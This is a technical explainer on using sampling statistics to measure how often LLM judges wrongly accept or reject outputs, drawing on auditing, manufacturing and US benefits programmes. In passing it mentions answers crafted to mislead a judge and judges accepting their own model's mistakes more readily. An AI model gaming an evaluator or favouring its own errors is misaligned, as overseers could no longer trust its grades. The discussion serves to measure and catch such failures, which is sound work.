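Some papers report that an evaluator has 100% precision, meaning that the researchers found no false acceptances. The lower bound on the evaluator's true precision depends on how many accepted outputs they checked, which can be far fewer than the number of outputs in the test.

Shen (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?*, used a language-model judge to grade resolutions of conflicting edits to a program. Shen first tested the judge on 292 resolutions from five conventional merge tools, which people had already labelled as good or bad. The judge accepted 117 resolutions, all good, and rejected 111 bad ones and 64 good ones. Shen concludes that the judge's acceptances can be trusted, but with only 117 of them, the share that are false could still be as high as 2.5%. Using all 292 resolutions in the formula would wrongly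 give 1.0%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the 292 include different tools' attempts at the same conflicts.

Shen then applied the judge to 132 resolutions written by two language models. A separate program found that five of these either did not parse as Java or contained duplicate declarations, and the judge had accepted four of the five. The judge accepted at most 85 of the 132, so if invalid code counts as bad, at least 4.7% of its acceptances were false. This exceeds the 2.5% bound, which applied only to the output of conventional merge tools.

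*D3-Gym* (Moussa, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 565 scientific programming tasks for training AI models. A language-model judge selected them from 1,263 candidates by checking whether each task's reference program produced meaningful output. One of the researchers reviewed 52 of the judge's decisions and found four wrongful rejections and no false acceptances. The reported sensitivity of 0.87 implies that the judge accepted 26 or 27 of the 52. The upper bound on the share of accepted tasks that were wrongly accepted is therefore 10.9% or 10.5%, so up to about 60 of the 565 tasks could have bad reference output. This bound holds only if the 52 decisions were a random sample.

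The same project had a second evaluator, a set of automatically written scripts that mark solutions to the tasks. Moussa and colleagues compared its verdicts on 424 solutions with those of scripts written by PhD students. The automatic scripts accepted only 9% of the solutions that failed the students' scripts, and the paper describes the automatic scripts' acceptances as reliable. But only about 59 of the 424 solutions were good, so the published rates imply that 33 of the 72 solutions the automatic scripts accepted were bad, a false acceptance share of 46%.

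Small samples of proofs leave the false acceptance share even more uncertain. In *QED*, experts endorsed 17 accepted proofs, which is compatible with a false acceptance share of up to 16%.

### Acceptance sampling in manufacturing

Factories use samples to decide whether to pass or reject a whole batch of goods, called a lot. An inspector draws n items at random and passes the lot if the number of defective items is at most c, the acceptance number. This is the simplest kind of plan in *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, part of a statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) applies such plans to labelled datasets. For the tax company, the lot is the list of accepted answers, and passing it means sending all of them to customers.

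The producer's risk is the chance that a sampling plan rejects a lot that is good enough, and the consumer's risk is the chance that it passes one that is too bad. To calculate these risks, the parties choose a defect rate that should normally pass (the acceptable quality level) and a higher one that should normally fail (the lot tolerance percent defective).

The operating characteristic curve shows the chance of passing a lot at each defect rate. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works through a plan that samples 52 items (n = 52) and passes the lot if no more than three are defective (c = 3). If 10% of the items in the lot are defective, the chances of finding zero, one, two or three defective items in the sample are 0.4%, 2.4%, 6.8% and 12.7%. The chance that the lot passes is their sum, 22.3%. Repeating the calculation at other defect rates gives the rest of the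 curve. The table compares this plan with the 59 clean checks described above and with a larger plan.

| Share of bad items in the lot | Chance of passing: n = 52, c = 3 | Chance of passing: n = 59, c = 0 | Chance of passing: n = 181, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% | 55.3% | 96.4% |
| 2% | 98.0% | 30.4% | 70.3% |
| 3% | 93.0% | 16.6% | 36.5% |
| 5% | 73.9% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 22.3% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

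NIST's plan would suit a company that accepts 2% bad answers and mainly wants to catch a share well above 10%. It is poor at ruling out 5%, because a list with that share passes about three times in four. Requiring 59 clean checks rules out 5%, but it also rejects 45% of lists with only 1% bad answers. To keep both the producer's risk (rejecting a list with 1% bad answers) and the consumer's risk (accepting a list with 5%) below one in twenty, the company needs at least 181 checks, with up to four bad answers allowed.

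NIST also considers having inspectors check every item in a rejected lot and replace the defective ones. With n = 52 and c = 3, a list of 6,000 answers of which 10% are bad passes only 22.3% of the time, so the average share of bad answers sent out falls to 2.2%. But the lawyer would have to read about 4,670 answers per list on average. A company that can make only 300 checks would have to withhold the failed list, or make the evaluator stricter and draw a new sample from the answers it then accepts.

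Under a plan with only two outcomes, the company also has to pass or reject a list when the evidence is unclear. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning*, which tested a system that releases an AI model's proposals only after checks, set a rule with three outcomes in advance, so that a small number of releases would not automatically count as success or failure. The company could also use three outcomes, with a limit of 5% bad answers. If the lawyer found 12 bad answers in 300, the one-sided 95% bounds would be 2.3% and 6.4%. Because the limit lies between them, the company would treat the result as undecided.

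### Attribute and discovery sampling in auditing

Auditors use similar calculations to test whether a company follows its controls, such as a rule that a manager must approve every invoice. In attribute sampling, the auditor counts the sampled items that depart from the control. Each departure is called a deviation, and the equivalent for an AI evaluator is a false acceptance.

To choose a sample size, the auditor needs a tolerable deviation rate, an expected deviation rate and an acceptable risk of relying on a control that doesn't work well enough. The PCAOB suggests a tolerable rate of 5% or less when the auditor relies heavily on both the control and the sample, and 10% or more when the auditor relies less on the control or has other evidence. In its example with a tolerable rate of 5%, a sample of 60 items is good enough if it has no deviations, but may not be if it has two or more.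 Two deviations in 60 is a rate of 3.3%, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 10%.

GAO's standard table for a tolerable rate of 5% allows no deviations in 45 items, one in 78, two in 105, three in 132 or four in 158. These samples are smaller than the ones above because the table uses 90% confidence. GAO explains that auditors usually get further assurance about controls from other work, such as interviews and tests of individual transactions. A company with no other evidence about its evaluator has less reason to settle for 90%. For some tests GAO uses 95% confidence and a sample of 58, one fewer than the exact calculation requires.

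The expected deviation rate determines which row of the table to use. An auditor who expects no deviations can choose the smallest sample, 45 items, while one who expects a few should start with a larger sample. Setting the expected rate too low makes the auditor more likely to reject a sound control. The PCAOB regards this mainly as a loss of efficiency, since the extra work that follows would ordinarily correct the mistake. Relying on an unsound control is more serious, because the audit may then miss errors in the accounts.

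Discovery sampling is attribute sampling with an expected rate of zero. It suits errors that should never happen, such as forged approvals, where a single case justifies an investigation. The PCAOB says that finding an irregularity ordinarily calls for wider consideration than finding an honest error, and GAO asks auditors to investigate the cause of every deviation. Likewise, when checking an AI evaluator, if the lawyer finds an accepted answer containing text designed to mislead the judge, the company should search for others, even if the upper bound on the overall share is low.

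### Rare errors and small groups

Random samples often miss rare but serious errors. Suppose six of the company's 6,000 accepted answers (0.1%) would lead a customer into tax fraud. The lawyer's sample of 300 has about a 26% chance of including any of them. To rule out an error rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence, the lawyer would have to check about 2,360 of the 6,000 answers and find no such errors. That is nearly eight times as many as the lawyer can read. For a very large set of answers, the number rises to 2,995.

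Safety tests of AI models also can't rule out rare failures with a small sample. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that a model which produces harmful output in 0.1% of trials would still have a 73% chance of a perfect result on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. Even a perfect result on the largest test set in that review, with 2,100 prompts, would only lower the upper bound on the rate of harmful output to 0.14%.

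If the company can tell in advance which answers would do the most harm if they were wrong, it can have the lawyer check all of those and sample from the rest. The PCAOB tells auditors to check every item for which they can't justify accepting any sampling risk, such as a transaction large enough to make the accounts materially wrong by itself. Auditors can also give larger amounts a higher chance of selection, as a later section explains.

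A random sample can also include too few outputs from a small group to give a useful estimate for that group. If 180 of the 6,000 accepted answers are about trusts, a sample of 300 will contain about nine of them. Even if all nine are good, the false acceptance share for trusts could be as high as 28%, and the overall estimate would barely reflect it because trust answers are only 3% of the total. To rule out a share of 5%, the lawyer would have to check 50 trust answers and find them all good, and a random sample of the whole list would need about 1,670 answers to include that many. GAO recommends separate samples for an organisation's different locations when the auditor has to treat them as separate populations. Here, that would mean drawing 50 answers directly from the 180, leaving the lawyer time to check 250 of the others.

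## Dividing checks between accepted and rejected outputs

A random sample of accepted answers measures the false acceptance share, but not how often the company's model is right or how many good answers the evaluator rejects. To measure those, the lawyer also has to read some rejected answers, and the company has to decide how many of her 300 checks to use on them.

### What checks of accepted outputs leave unknown

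Suppose the lawyer has read enough accepted answers for the company to know that the false acceptance share is exactly 10%. Then 5,400 of the 6,000 accepted answers are good, but any number of the 4,000 rejected ones could be good too. The table shows the two extremes on either side of the true figures.

| | If every rejected answer is bad | True figures | If every rejected answer is good |
|---|---|---|---|
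| Base rate | 54% | 60% | 94% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 90% | 57% |
| False-positive rate | 13% | 15% | 100% |

The range for the base rate is 40 points wide because the evaluator rejected 40% of the answers, and reading more accepted answers can't narrow it. If the evaluator had rejected only 2%, the range would be two points wide, and the company could reasonably skip the rejected answers. Even with the 40-point range, the lower end of 54% is enough if the company only has to show that more than half of its model's answers are good.

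Checking rejected answers also matters more if the company might make the evaluator more lenient, because the newly accepted answers would come from the rejected pile, which the lawyer hasn't read. If the company makes the evaluator stricter instead, her existing grades cover the answers that still pass, since they are a subset of those it accepts now.

### Verification bias

If the lawyer reads mostly accepted answers and only a few rejected ones, calculating the evaluator's error rates directly from that sample will distort them. Medical researchers call this verification bias. For example, doctors usually recommend a prostate biopsy only to men whose blood test result is above a threshold, so the men whose true condition researchers learn have mostly tested positive.

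*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example of 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and five of those have cancer. Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%, and was normal for 35 of the 60 patients without cancer, a specificity of 58%. Both figures are badly wrong because most patients with normal scans had no biopsy.

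Begg and Greenes proposed a correction in 1983 that assumes patients who had a biopsy are representative of those with the same scan result who didn't. Two-thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, which implies about 67 cancers among all 100. One-eighth of those with normal scans had cancer, which implies 50 among all 400. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%, although the scan had seemed to catch nearly every cancer. The corrected specificity is 91%.

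The same thing happens if the tax lawyer reads 280 accepted answers and 20 rejected ones. The table shows a typical result.

| | Good, among those checked | Bad, among those checked | Answers each check represents | Estimated good | Estimated bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 252 | 28 | 21.4 | 5,400 | 600 |
| Rejected | 3 | 17 | 200 | 600 | 3,400 |

Without weights, the evaluator seems to have accepted 252 of 255 good answers and 28 of 45 bad ones, which gives a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 62%, and the base rate seems to be 85%. The correction weights each checked answer by one divided by its probability of being selected for checking. The lawyer read 20 of the 4,000 rejected answers, so each of them represents 200. With these weights, the estimates return to 90% for sensitivity, 15% for the false-positive rate and 60% for the base rate.

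Results from a sample split evenly between the evaluator's verdicts also need weighting to estimate the overall rate of good outputs. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) describes a check of a language-model judge in which experts regraded 135 outputs for each type of score, 15 from each of nine models, spread evenly over the levels the judge had assigned. The paper warns that the results describe the judge's reliability on this sample, not its average agreement with experts on the raw output. If the tax lawyer read 150 accepted and 150 rejected answers, about 52.5% of the 300 would be good, although the true base rate is 60%.

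Weighting works only if an answer's quality didn't directly influence whether it was selected. The correction in *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a breast cancer study, allows selection to depend on the test result and on other recorded information, such as imaging, but not directly on the disease. The company would break this condition if it gave the lawyer 20 rejected answers that employees had flagged because they looked right. If ten of those were good, weighting would turn them into 2,000 good rejected answers and produce a base rate of 74%. Drawing the rejected answers at random avoids the problem.

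When several tests affect who gets checked, the correction has to account for all of them. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes how to do this for three prostate screening tests. A company that runs its answers through both a rule-based checker and a language-model judge could likewise treat each combination of verdicts as a separate group.

Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate still has random error. In the tax example, the company checks only 20 of its 4,000 rejected answers. About a third of the time, the lawyer would by chance find at most one good answer or at least five among those 20. Finding one would put the estimated sensitivity at 96%, and finding five would put it at 84%. Cronin and Vickers show the same problem in their cancer example, where finding two cancers instead of five among the 40 patients with normal scans would raise the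 corrected sensitivity from 57% to 77%. Finding none would raise it to 100%.

Cronin and Vickers cite a 2004 study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The study found no missed cases among the women who tested negative and were then examined, but a single missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%. The estimate was much more stable in a heart disease study with 32 missed cases. Its corrected sensitivity was 65%, and seven fewer or eight more missed cases would have changed it by only three percentage points.

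### How many checks each decision should get

The company can avoid relying on a handful of rejected answers by setting the number of checks for each decision in advance and drawing each sample at random. Some benefits agencies and online platforms do this, as the next section describes. Call the pass rate P, the false acceptance share f and the wrongful rejection share w. The base rate is then

base rate = P(1 − f) + (1 − P)w

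In the example, this is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60. The company knows P exactly because the evaluator has judged every answer, so it needs the lawyer's checks only to estimate f and w.

If she makes n checks and a share x of them are on accepted answers, the variance of the estimated base rate, multiplied by n, is

P²f(1 − f)/x + (1 − P)²w(1 − w)/(1 − x)

This treats the lists as much longer than the samples. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives the split with the smallest variance:

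x/(1 − x) = P√(f(1 − f)) / ((1 − P)√(w(1 − w)))

Each group should get checks in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its grades, a rule called Neyman allocation. For accepted answers the product is 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18, and for rejected answers it is 0.4 × 0.357 = 0.143. So 56% of the checks, or 167 of the 300, should go to accepted answers and the other 133 to rejected ones. The variance per check (the variance times n) is then (0.18 + 0.143)² = 0.104.

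If the lawyer instead read a plain random sample of all 10,000 answers and the company ignored the evaluator's verdicts, the variance per check would be 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240. Dividing the 300 checks between accepted and rejected answers therefore gives the same precision as about 690 plain random checks, and it cuts the 95% margin of error from 5.5 points to 3.7.

In this example, most of the gain comes from treating the two groups separately, and the split hardly matters. Splitting the checks 60/40, in proportion to group size, gives 0.105, and splitting them equally gives 0.106. The split matters more when one group is much larger than the other. The table shows the variance per check for the same evaluator at the four base rates used earlier.

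| Base rate | Pass rate | Plain random sample | Split in proportion to group size | 56% to accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82.5% | 0.090 | 0.058 | 0.039 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 | 0.105 | 0.104 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.160 | 0.091 | 0.069 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0.0099 | 0.0095 | 0.0043 |

The best split is 56% in every row. If the formula is rewritten in terms of the sensitivity s and the false-positive rate a, the base rate cancels out:

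x/(1 − x) = √(sa / ((1 − s)(1 − a)))

The best split depends only on how strict the evaluator is. The legal judge in *Beyond Case Law* accepted 85% of good answers and about 3% of bad ones, so only 30% of checks should go to its accepted answers. The lenient verifier on MATH-500 accepted 84% of correct answers and 34% of wrong ones, so 62% of checks should go to the answers it accepted.

This split is best for estimating the base rate, but it estimates the false acceptance share less precisely. With 167 checks of accepted answers instead of 300, the margin of error on the 10% share grows from about 3.4 points to 4.6. A company that cares only about what it sends to customers should put all its checks on accepted answers.

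The best split depends on the shares that the checks are supposed to measure, so Choi and colleagues first check ten outputs from each group and use the results to divide the remaining checks. They add 0.5 to each group's count of correct outputs and 1 to its sample size, so that ten identical grades don't imply a group with no variation. Suppose the tax lawyer finds no bad answers among ten accepted ones, which happens 35% of the time, and two good answers among ten rejected ones. The rule then assigns 120 of the remaining 280 checks to accepted answers, for a total of 130 instead of the ideal 167. The variance is only about 6% higher than with the best split.

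*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) skips this first round. It treats the judge's score for each output as the probability that a person would approve it, and assigns more checks to groups where those probabilities imply more disagreement among the grades. This saves checks, but it requires the judge's scores to reflect how likely the judge is to be wrong. The paper finds that the rule can assign too few checks to a group that still contributes a lot of uncertainty.

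### Three ways to correct a pass rate

Sampling by decision is one of three common ways to turn a pass rate into an estimate of the base rate. Another is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It solves the earlier formula for the pass rate, P = ts + (1 − t)a, for the base rate t:

t = (P − a) / (s − a)

For the company, the formula gives (0.60 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.60. Cai and colleagues correct rewards with a formula of the same form, applied to one answer at a time. To use the formula, the company needs to measure how often the evaluator accepts good answers and how often it accepts bad ones, using a set of each that the lawyer has graded.

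In prediction-powered inference, the lawyer grades a simple random sample of all the answers, both accepted and rejected. The company then subtracts the evaluator's average error in the sample from the pass rate. If she finds 22 false acceptances and 14 wrongful rejections in 300 answers, the evaluator has accepted a net eight too many, or 2.7% of the sample, and the estimate is 60% − 2.7% = 57.3%.

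A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the lawyer's own grades and uses the evaluator only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose 59% of her sample is good, and the evaluator accepted 58% of the sample but 60% of all answers, so the sample is slightly worse than the full list. PPI++ multiplies the two-point difference by a weight, here 0.75, and estimates 59% + 1.5% = 60.5%. When the evaluator has judged far more answers than the lawyer has checked, the best weight is the share of good answers among accepted ones minus the share among rejected ones, here 90% − 15% = 75%, or 0.75. If the evaluator is no better than chance, the weight is zero and the estimate depends only on the lawyer's grades.

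The table compares the methods for the company's evaluator, assuming an unlimited supply of judged answers.

| Method | What the checks estimate | Variance per check | 95% margin with 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's grades alone | base rate | 0.240 | 5.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | sensitivity and false-positive rate | 0.185 | 4.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | evaluator's average error | 0.120 | 3.9 points |
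| PPI++ with the best weight | base rate, adjusted for the sample's pass rate | 0.105 | 3.7 points |
| By decision, with the best split | false acceptance and wrongful rejection shares | 0.104 | 3.7 points |

Rogan–Gladen is less precise because it divides by s − a, a measure of the evaluator's quality known as Youden's index. Dividing by 0.75 enlarges any error in the estimated rates by a third, and dividing by 0.2 would make it five times as large. The 0.185 is also calculated for the best mix of good and bad answers among the 300, which is hard to arrange because nobody knows which kind an answer is until the lawyer grades it. Lee and colleagues propose grading ten answers of each kind first and using the evaluator's error rates on them to set the mix. For the company, their rule gives 165 good answers and 135 bad ones.

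Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this ranking holds for large random samples. With such a sample of labelled outputs, and when both grades are pass or fail, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any well-behaved method can be. Estimating the share of good outputs within each decision from the same sample is equally precise. Plain prediction-powered inference comes next and Rogan–Gladen last, unless the judge is perfect. Sampling by decision can be more precise than all of these, because it doesn't rely on a random sample of all outputs. The improvement is negligible in this example, but at a base rate of 1% the variance falls by more than half, as the earlier table shows.

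The differences can be large in practice. Chen and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses, to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. They gave each method a random tenth of the votes, between 41 and 49 for each pair of models, plus a language-model judge's verdicts on the rest. The best methods produced 90% intervals with an average width of 0.27 to 0.30. Rogan–Gladen's were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is nearly useless for a number between zero and one. The judges were poor, with a Youden's index between 0.14 and 0.46. Even the best methods gained nothing from them, since the human votes alone would have given intervals about 0.25 wide.

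*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about judges that score how AI affects occupations. The judges' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in workers' ratings. Even the best linear correction can therefore reduce the standard deviation of an estimate by only about 4.3%. In the paper's tests, the corrected intervals were wider than those from human ratings alone. The company's evaluator explains 56% of the variation in the lawyer's grades, which is enough to reduce the standard deviation by 34%.

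Other methods work better with few checks, or reveal more about the judge. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keep the error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. This adds some bias but reduces noise. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. Their test detects safe models less often than tests based on prediction-powered inference, but it shows how often the judge makes each kind of error, which helps users choose a judge.

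### When the base rate changes after calibration

In the comparison so far, the lawyer's checks come from the batch of answers being measured. Because her time is expensive, the company might instead use last month's checks to correct this month's pass rate. Suppose the questions become harder, as in the first section. The base rate drops from 60% to 20% and the pass rate drops to 30%, but the evaluator's error rates stay the same.

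Correcting by decision with last month's shares gives 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 37.5%, which is nearly twice the true figure and worse than no correction. The shares are out of date because 40% of accepted answers are now bad, up from 10%. Rogan–Gladen corrects the acceptance rate using the sensitivity and false-positive rate, which haven't changed, so it gives the correct figure of 20%.

Lee and colleagues tested this in a simulation. Their judge had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3, and the model under test was right half the time. They varied the share of correct answers in the calibration set (the answers people had graded) from 25% to 75%, and averaged the results over 10,000 runs, each with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. Only the Rogan–Gladen formula stayed unbiased. The table shows what each formula gives at 25%, at 75%, and for the company.

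| Method | Company: true rate 20%, calibrated at 60% | Simulation: true rate 50%, calibrated at 75% | Simulation: true rate 50%, calibrated at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected pass rate | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| By decision | 37.5% | 66% | 32% |

This makes Rogan–Gladen attractive for a company that wants to grade one set of answers and use it for years. But an unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to use. Lee and colleagues also used a judge to estimate how often people preferred each of six models' responses, and ranked the models by these win rates. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and a tenth of the data for calibration, the uncorrected win rates put all six models in the right order in 86% of trials, and the corrected ones in only 46%. The judge's errors had barely affected the order, so removing them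 did not make up for the noise the correction added. With 40% of the data for calibration, the corrected ranking was right in 75% of trials, compared with 61% for the uncorrected one. The correction also helped with a worse judge, Gemini-3-Flash, raising the share of trials with the right ranking from zero to 37%.

### When the evaluator's error rates change too

The Rogan–Gladen estimator can reuse old checks only if the evaluator's sensitivity and false-positive rate stay the same. Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct, but acknowledge that length or style could also affect the verdict.

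In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested the assumption on two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A language-model judge read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct choice. The answer key served as the trusted reference. Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers to a third of the questions and used them to correct both models' pass rates on the rest. A company would do the same if it had grades for its current model and wanted to try a new one without paying for more grades.

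Gemma answered 76.6% of the biology questions correctly, and Qwen answered 71.8%. The table shows how Mistral Large, one of the judges, evaluated their answers.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| True share correct | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Correct answers accepted (sensitivity) | 74.6% | 98.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted (false-positive rate) | 65.2% | 60.5% |
| Youden's index | 0.09 | 0.38 |
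| Pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% |

The judge accepted nearly all of Qwen's correct answers but only three-quarters of Gemma's, so Gemma's pass rate was 12.7 points lower than Qwen's when Gemma was really 4.8 points ahead. Correcting the pass rates with shared error rates made the error larger. The term *a* appears in both models' estimates and cancels out of the difference, so the corrected gap is the gap in pass rates divided by Qwen's Youden's index. Dividing −12.7 points by 0.38 gives about −33 points (95% interval −49 to −19). With the other judge, Gemma 4 31B, the corrected gap was −22 points (−34 to −12). A reader would conclude from either interval that Qwen was clearly better.

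Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but left Rogan–Gladen too noisy to use. With Mistral Large, its interval for the gap ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ with separate checks for each model got the direction right but estimated the gap at about 14 points, which was too high, and most of its intervals missed the true value. Sharing checks doesn't avoid the problem either, because Fiedler proves that PPI++ becomes the Rogan–Gladen formula when it uses shared error rates to correct a second model.

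The biology result is an extreme case. The judge assessed reasoning while the answer key recorded only the final choice, so rejecting a correct choice for poor reasoning counted as a wrongful rejection. Part of the difference between the models may come from how they explain their answers. But the shared correction was also inaccurate on the mathematics questions, even though the judges were better and their Youden's index did not differ significantly between the models. The two models were practically tied, but the correction put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, with intervals that excluded zero.

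Other studies suggest that a judge's error rate often depends on which model wrote the answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models answer medical questions about images and had each model judge every wrong answer, without revealing which model had written it. Some models accept more wrong answers than others, and some models' mistakes are harder to spot, so the analysis adjusted for both. Every model was still more likely to accept its own mistakes than other models' mistakes. A company that uses one model as both author and judge would therefore underestimate the judge's false-positive rate if it measured that rate on another model's answers.

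As the first section explained, a stronger model can also raise the false-positive rate. Iyengar found this on three programming benchmarks. For evaluators that give scores, he traced the increase to the threshold, which can work for one model's answers but be too lenient for a better model's. The rate is likely to change when a company replaces its model, which is also when it most wants to reuse its old checks.

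Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's index for each model, and the difference between models, with confidence intervals. A clear difference is a good reason not to share error rates, but the mathematics questions show that sharing can be unsafe even without one. The comparison also requires some trusted grades for each model, which reduces the saving.

Drawing new checks from each model's own accepted and rejected answers is safer, because the lawyer doesn't have to assume that error rates carry over from one model to another, but it takes more of her time. If she split her 300 checks equally between two models like the company's, the margin of error on the difference between their base rates would be about 7 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 320 checks for each model.

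## Sampling by decision in audits, benefits and content moderation

Auditors, benefits agencies, litigators and online platforms have long drawn separate samples of cases based on how each case was decided. Their designs differ mainly in how they treat refusals, and each design leaves some cases out of both samples.

### Testing accounts in both directions

A company's accounts can include a sale that never happened or omit one that did. An auditor looks for invented sales by picking entries from the sales ledger and asking for the shipping document behind each one, which is called vouching. This cannot reveal an unrecorded sale, because there is no ledger entry to pick. The auditor looks for unrecorded sales by picking shipping documents and searching for each one in the ledger, which is called tracing. The PCAOB's sampling standard gives a similar example for debts. An auditor can find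 bills missing from the accounts by sampling payments made after the end of the year and checking whether the company owed the money before the year ended.

Suppose a ledger lists 5,000 sales, of which 50 are invented, and omits 200 real ones. A random sample of entries would put the invented share at about 1%. Reading all 5,000 would give the exact share but reveal none of the omissions. The tax company's list of accepted answers has the same limitation, because it doesn't include wrongly rejected answers.

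The company has one advantage over an auditor, who has to find a record that someone kept for another purpose. If the company keeps its rejected answers, it already has a list to sample. If it deletes them, or if an earlier filter discards some questions before the evaluator sees them, it has to start from its log of customers' questions and look for those that never got an answer.

Auditors concentrate on the errors that managers have a motive to make. Managers who want to impress investors tend to overstate sales and understate debts, so the ledger is a good starting point for checking sales, and outside documents are better for debts. Neither starting point reveals a sale that left no trace in the ledger or the shipping records, and a convincing forged document can go undetected from both. Sample sizes come from tables like GAO's, described earlier. Auditors don't normally publish the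 deviation rates they find at each client, so there is no general error rate to quote.

### Unemployment insurance

US states check unemployment insurance payments and denials in nearly equal numbers. State agencies decide who receives benefits. Under a federal programme called Benefit Accuracy Measurement, each state draws random samples of paid and denied claims every week, and independent state investigators audit them. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) sets the minimum at 480 paid claims a year, or 360 in the ten smallest states. Every state must also sample 150 of each of three types of denial. Monetary denials mostly concern people who earned too little to qualify, separation denials concern how claimants left their last job, and nonseparation denials cover other grounds, such as not looking for work.

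Because each type has a fixed quota, even an uncommon kind of denial gets 150 checks. If a fifth of one type were wrong, 150 checks would measure that share with a margin of error of about 6.4 percentage points. This is enough to spot a serious problem in one state, but not a small change from one year to the next. To get one error rate for all denials, a state has to weight each type's error rate by its share of all denials, as the tax company does with its accepted and rejected answers.

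States can't easily choose convenient cases. The U.S. Department of Labor supplies the random starting numbers for each weekly draw, one for paid claims and one for each type of denial. States must also complete at least 98% of the year's sampled cases, so they can't drop many of the difficult ones.

The U.S. Department of Labor estimates that 13.14% of benefit spending in fiscal year 2025 was improper, or about $4.95 billion out of $37.7 billion. The previous year's estimate was 14.41%. Both figures are shares of dollars, not claims, and include underpayments as well as overpayments. The department could not classify another 1.7% of spending either way. It also counts a payment as improper if the agency acted correctly on the information it had but later information showed the amount was wrong. An AI evaluator can make the same kind of mistake if it sees only the text of an answer while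 the lawyer can consult the customer's file.

The 13.14% covers only payments. The department produces separate error rates for denials, but they are not directly comparable because the reviews differ in scope. For a paid claim, investigators examine every earlier decision that affected the claimant's eligibility for that week. For a denied claim, they examine only the type of issue that led to the denial. If an agency wrongly refuses someone for quitting a job, and that person also hasn't been looking for work, investigators would look only at the quitting issue. They would find the denial unjustified but would not establish whether the person should have been paid.

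The tax company would face the same problem if the lawyer checked only the evaluator's stated objection to each rejected answer. The evaluator might object to a correct citation in an answer that gives the wrong tax rate. To measure the wrongful rejection share, she has to grade the whole answer.

The programme also excludes temporary benefits, including those that Congress created during the pandemic. The department used a one-time review to estimate the error rate for one of these, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, at 18.53%. Similarly, a company's regular sample might not cover a new product launched under pressure.

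### Food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the US buy food, also samples approvals and refusals separately. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 275.10 Scope and purpose* calls households that receive benefits active cases, and those whose benefits a state has denied, suspended or ended negative cases. Under *§ 275.11 Sampling*, a state with a large caseload must review at least 2,400 active and 800 negative cases a year. It can reduce these to 1,020 and 680 if it agrees not to challenge the resulting error rates on the basis of sample size. States with the smallest caseloads review 300 active and 150 negative cases.

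States usually take every kth case from a random starting point and spread the reviews over the year. They may not replace a selected household with another, even if it is hard to reach. Federal reviewers then recheck some of the active cases that the state has completed, which makes it harder for a state to hide its own errors. The Code of Federal Regulations normally requires at least 400 of these second reviews for a large state that chose the smaller sample.

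USDA (2026), the federal agriculture department, reports a national payment error rate of 10.62% for fiscal year 2025, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments. The rate excludes small errors, and the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Quality Control (QC) Error Tolerance Threshold for Fiscal Year (FY) 2026* (2025) gives the limit as $57 for 2025 and $58 for 2026.

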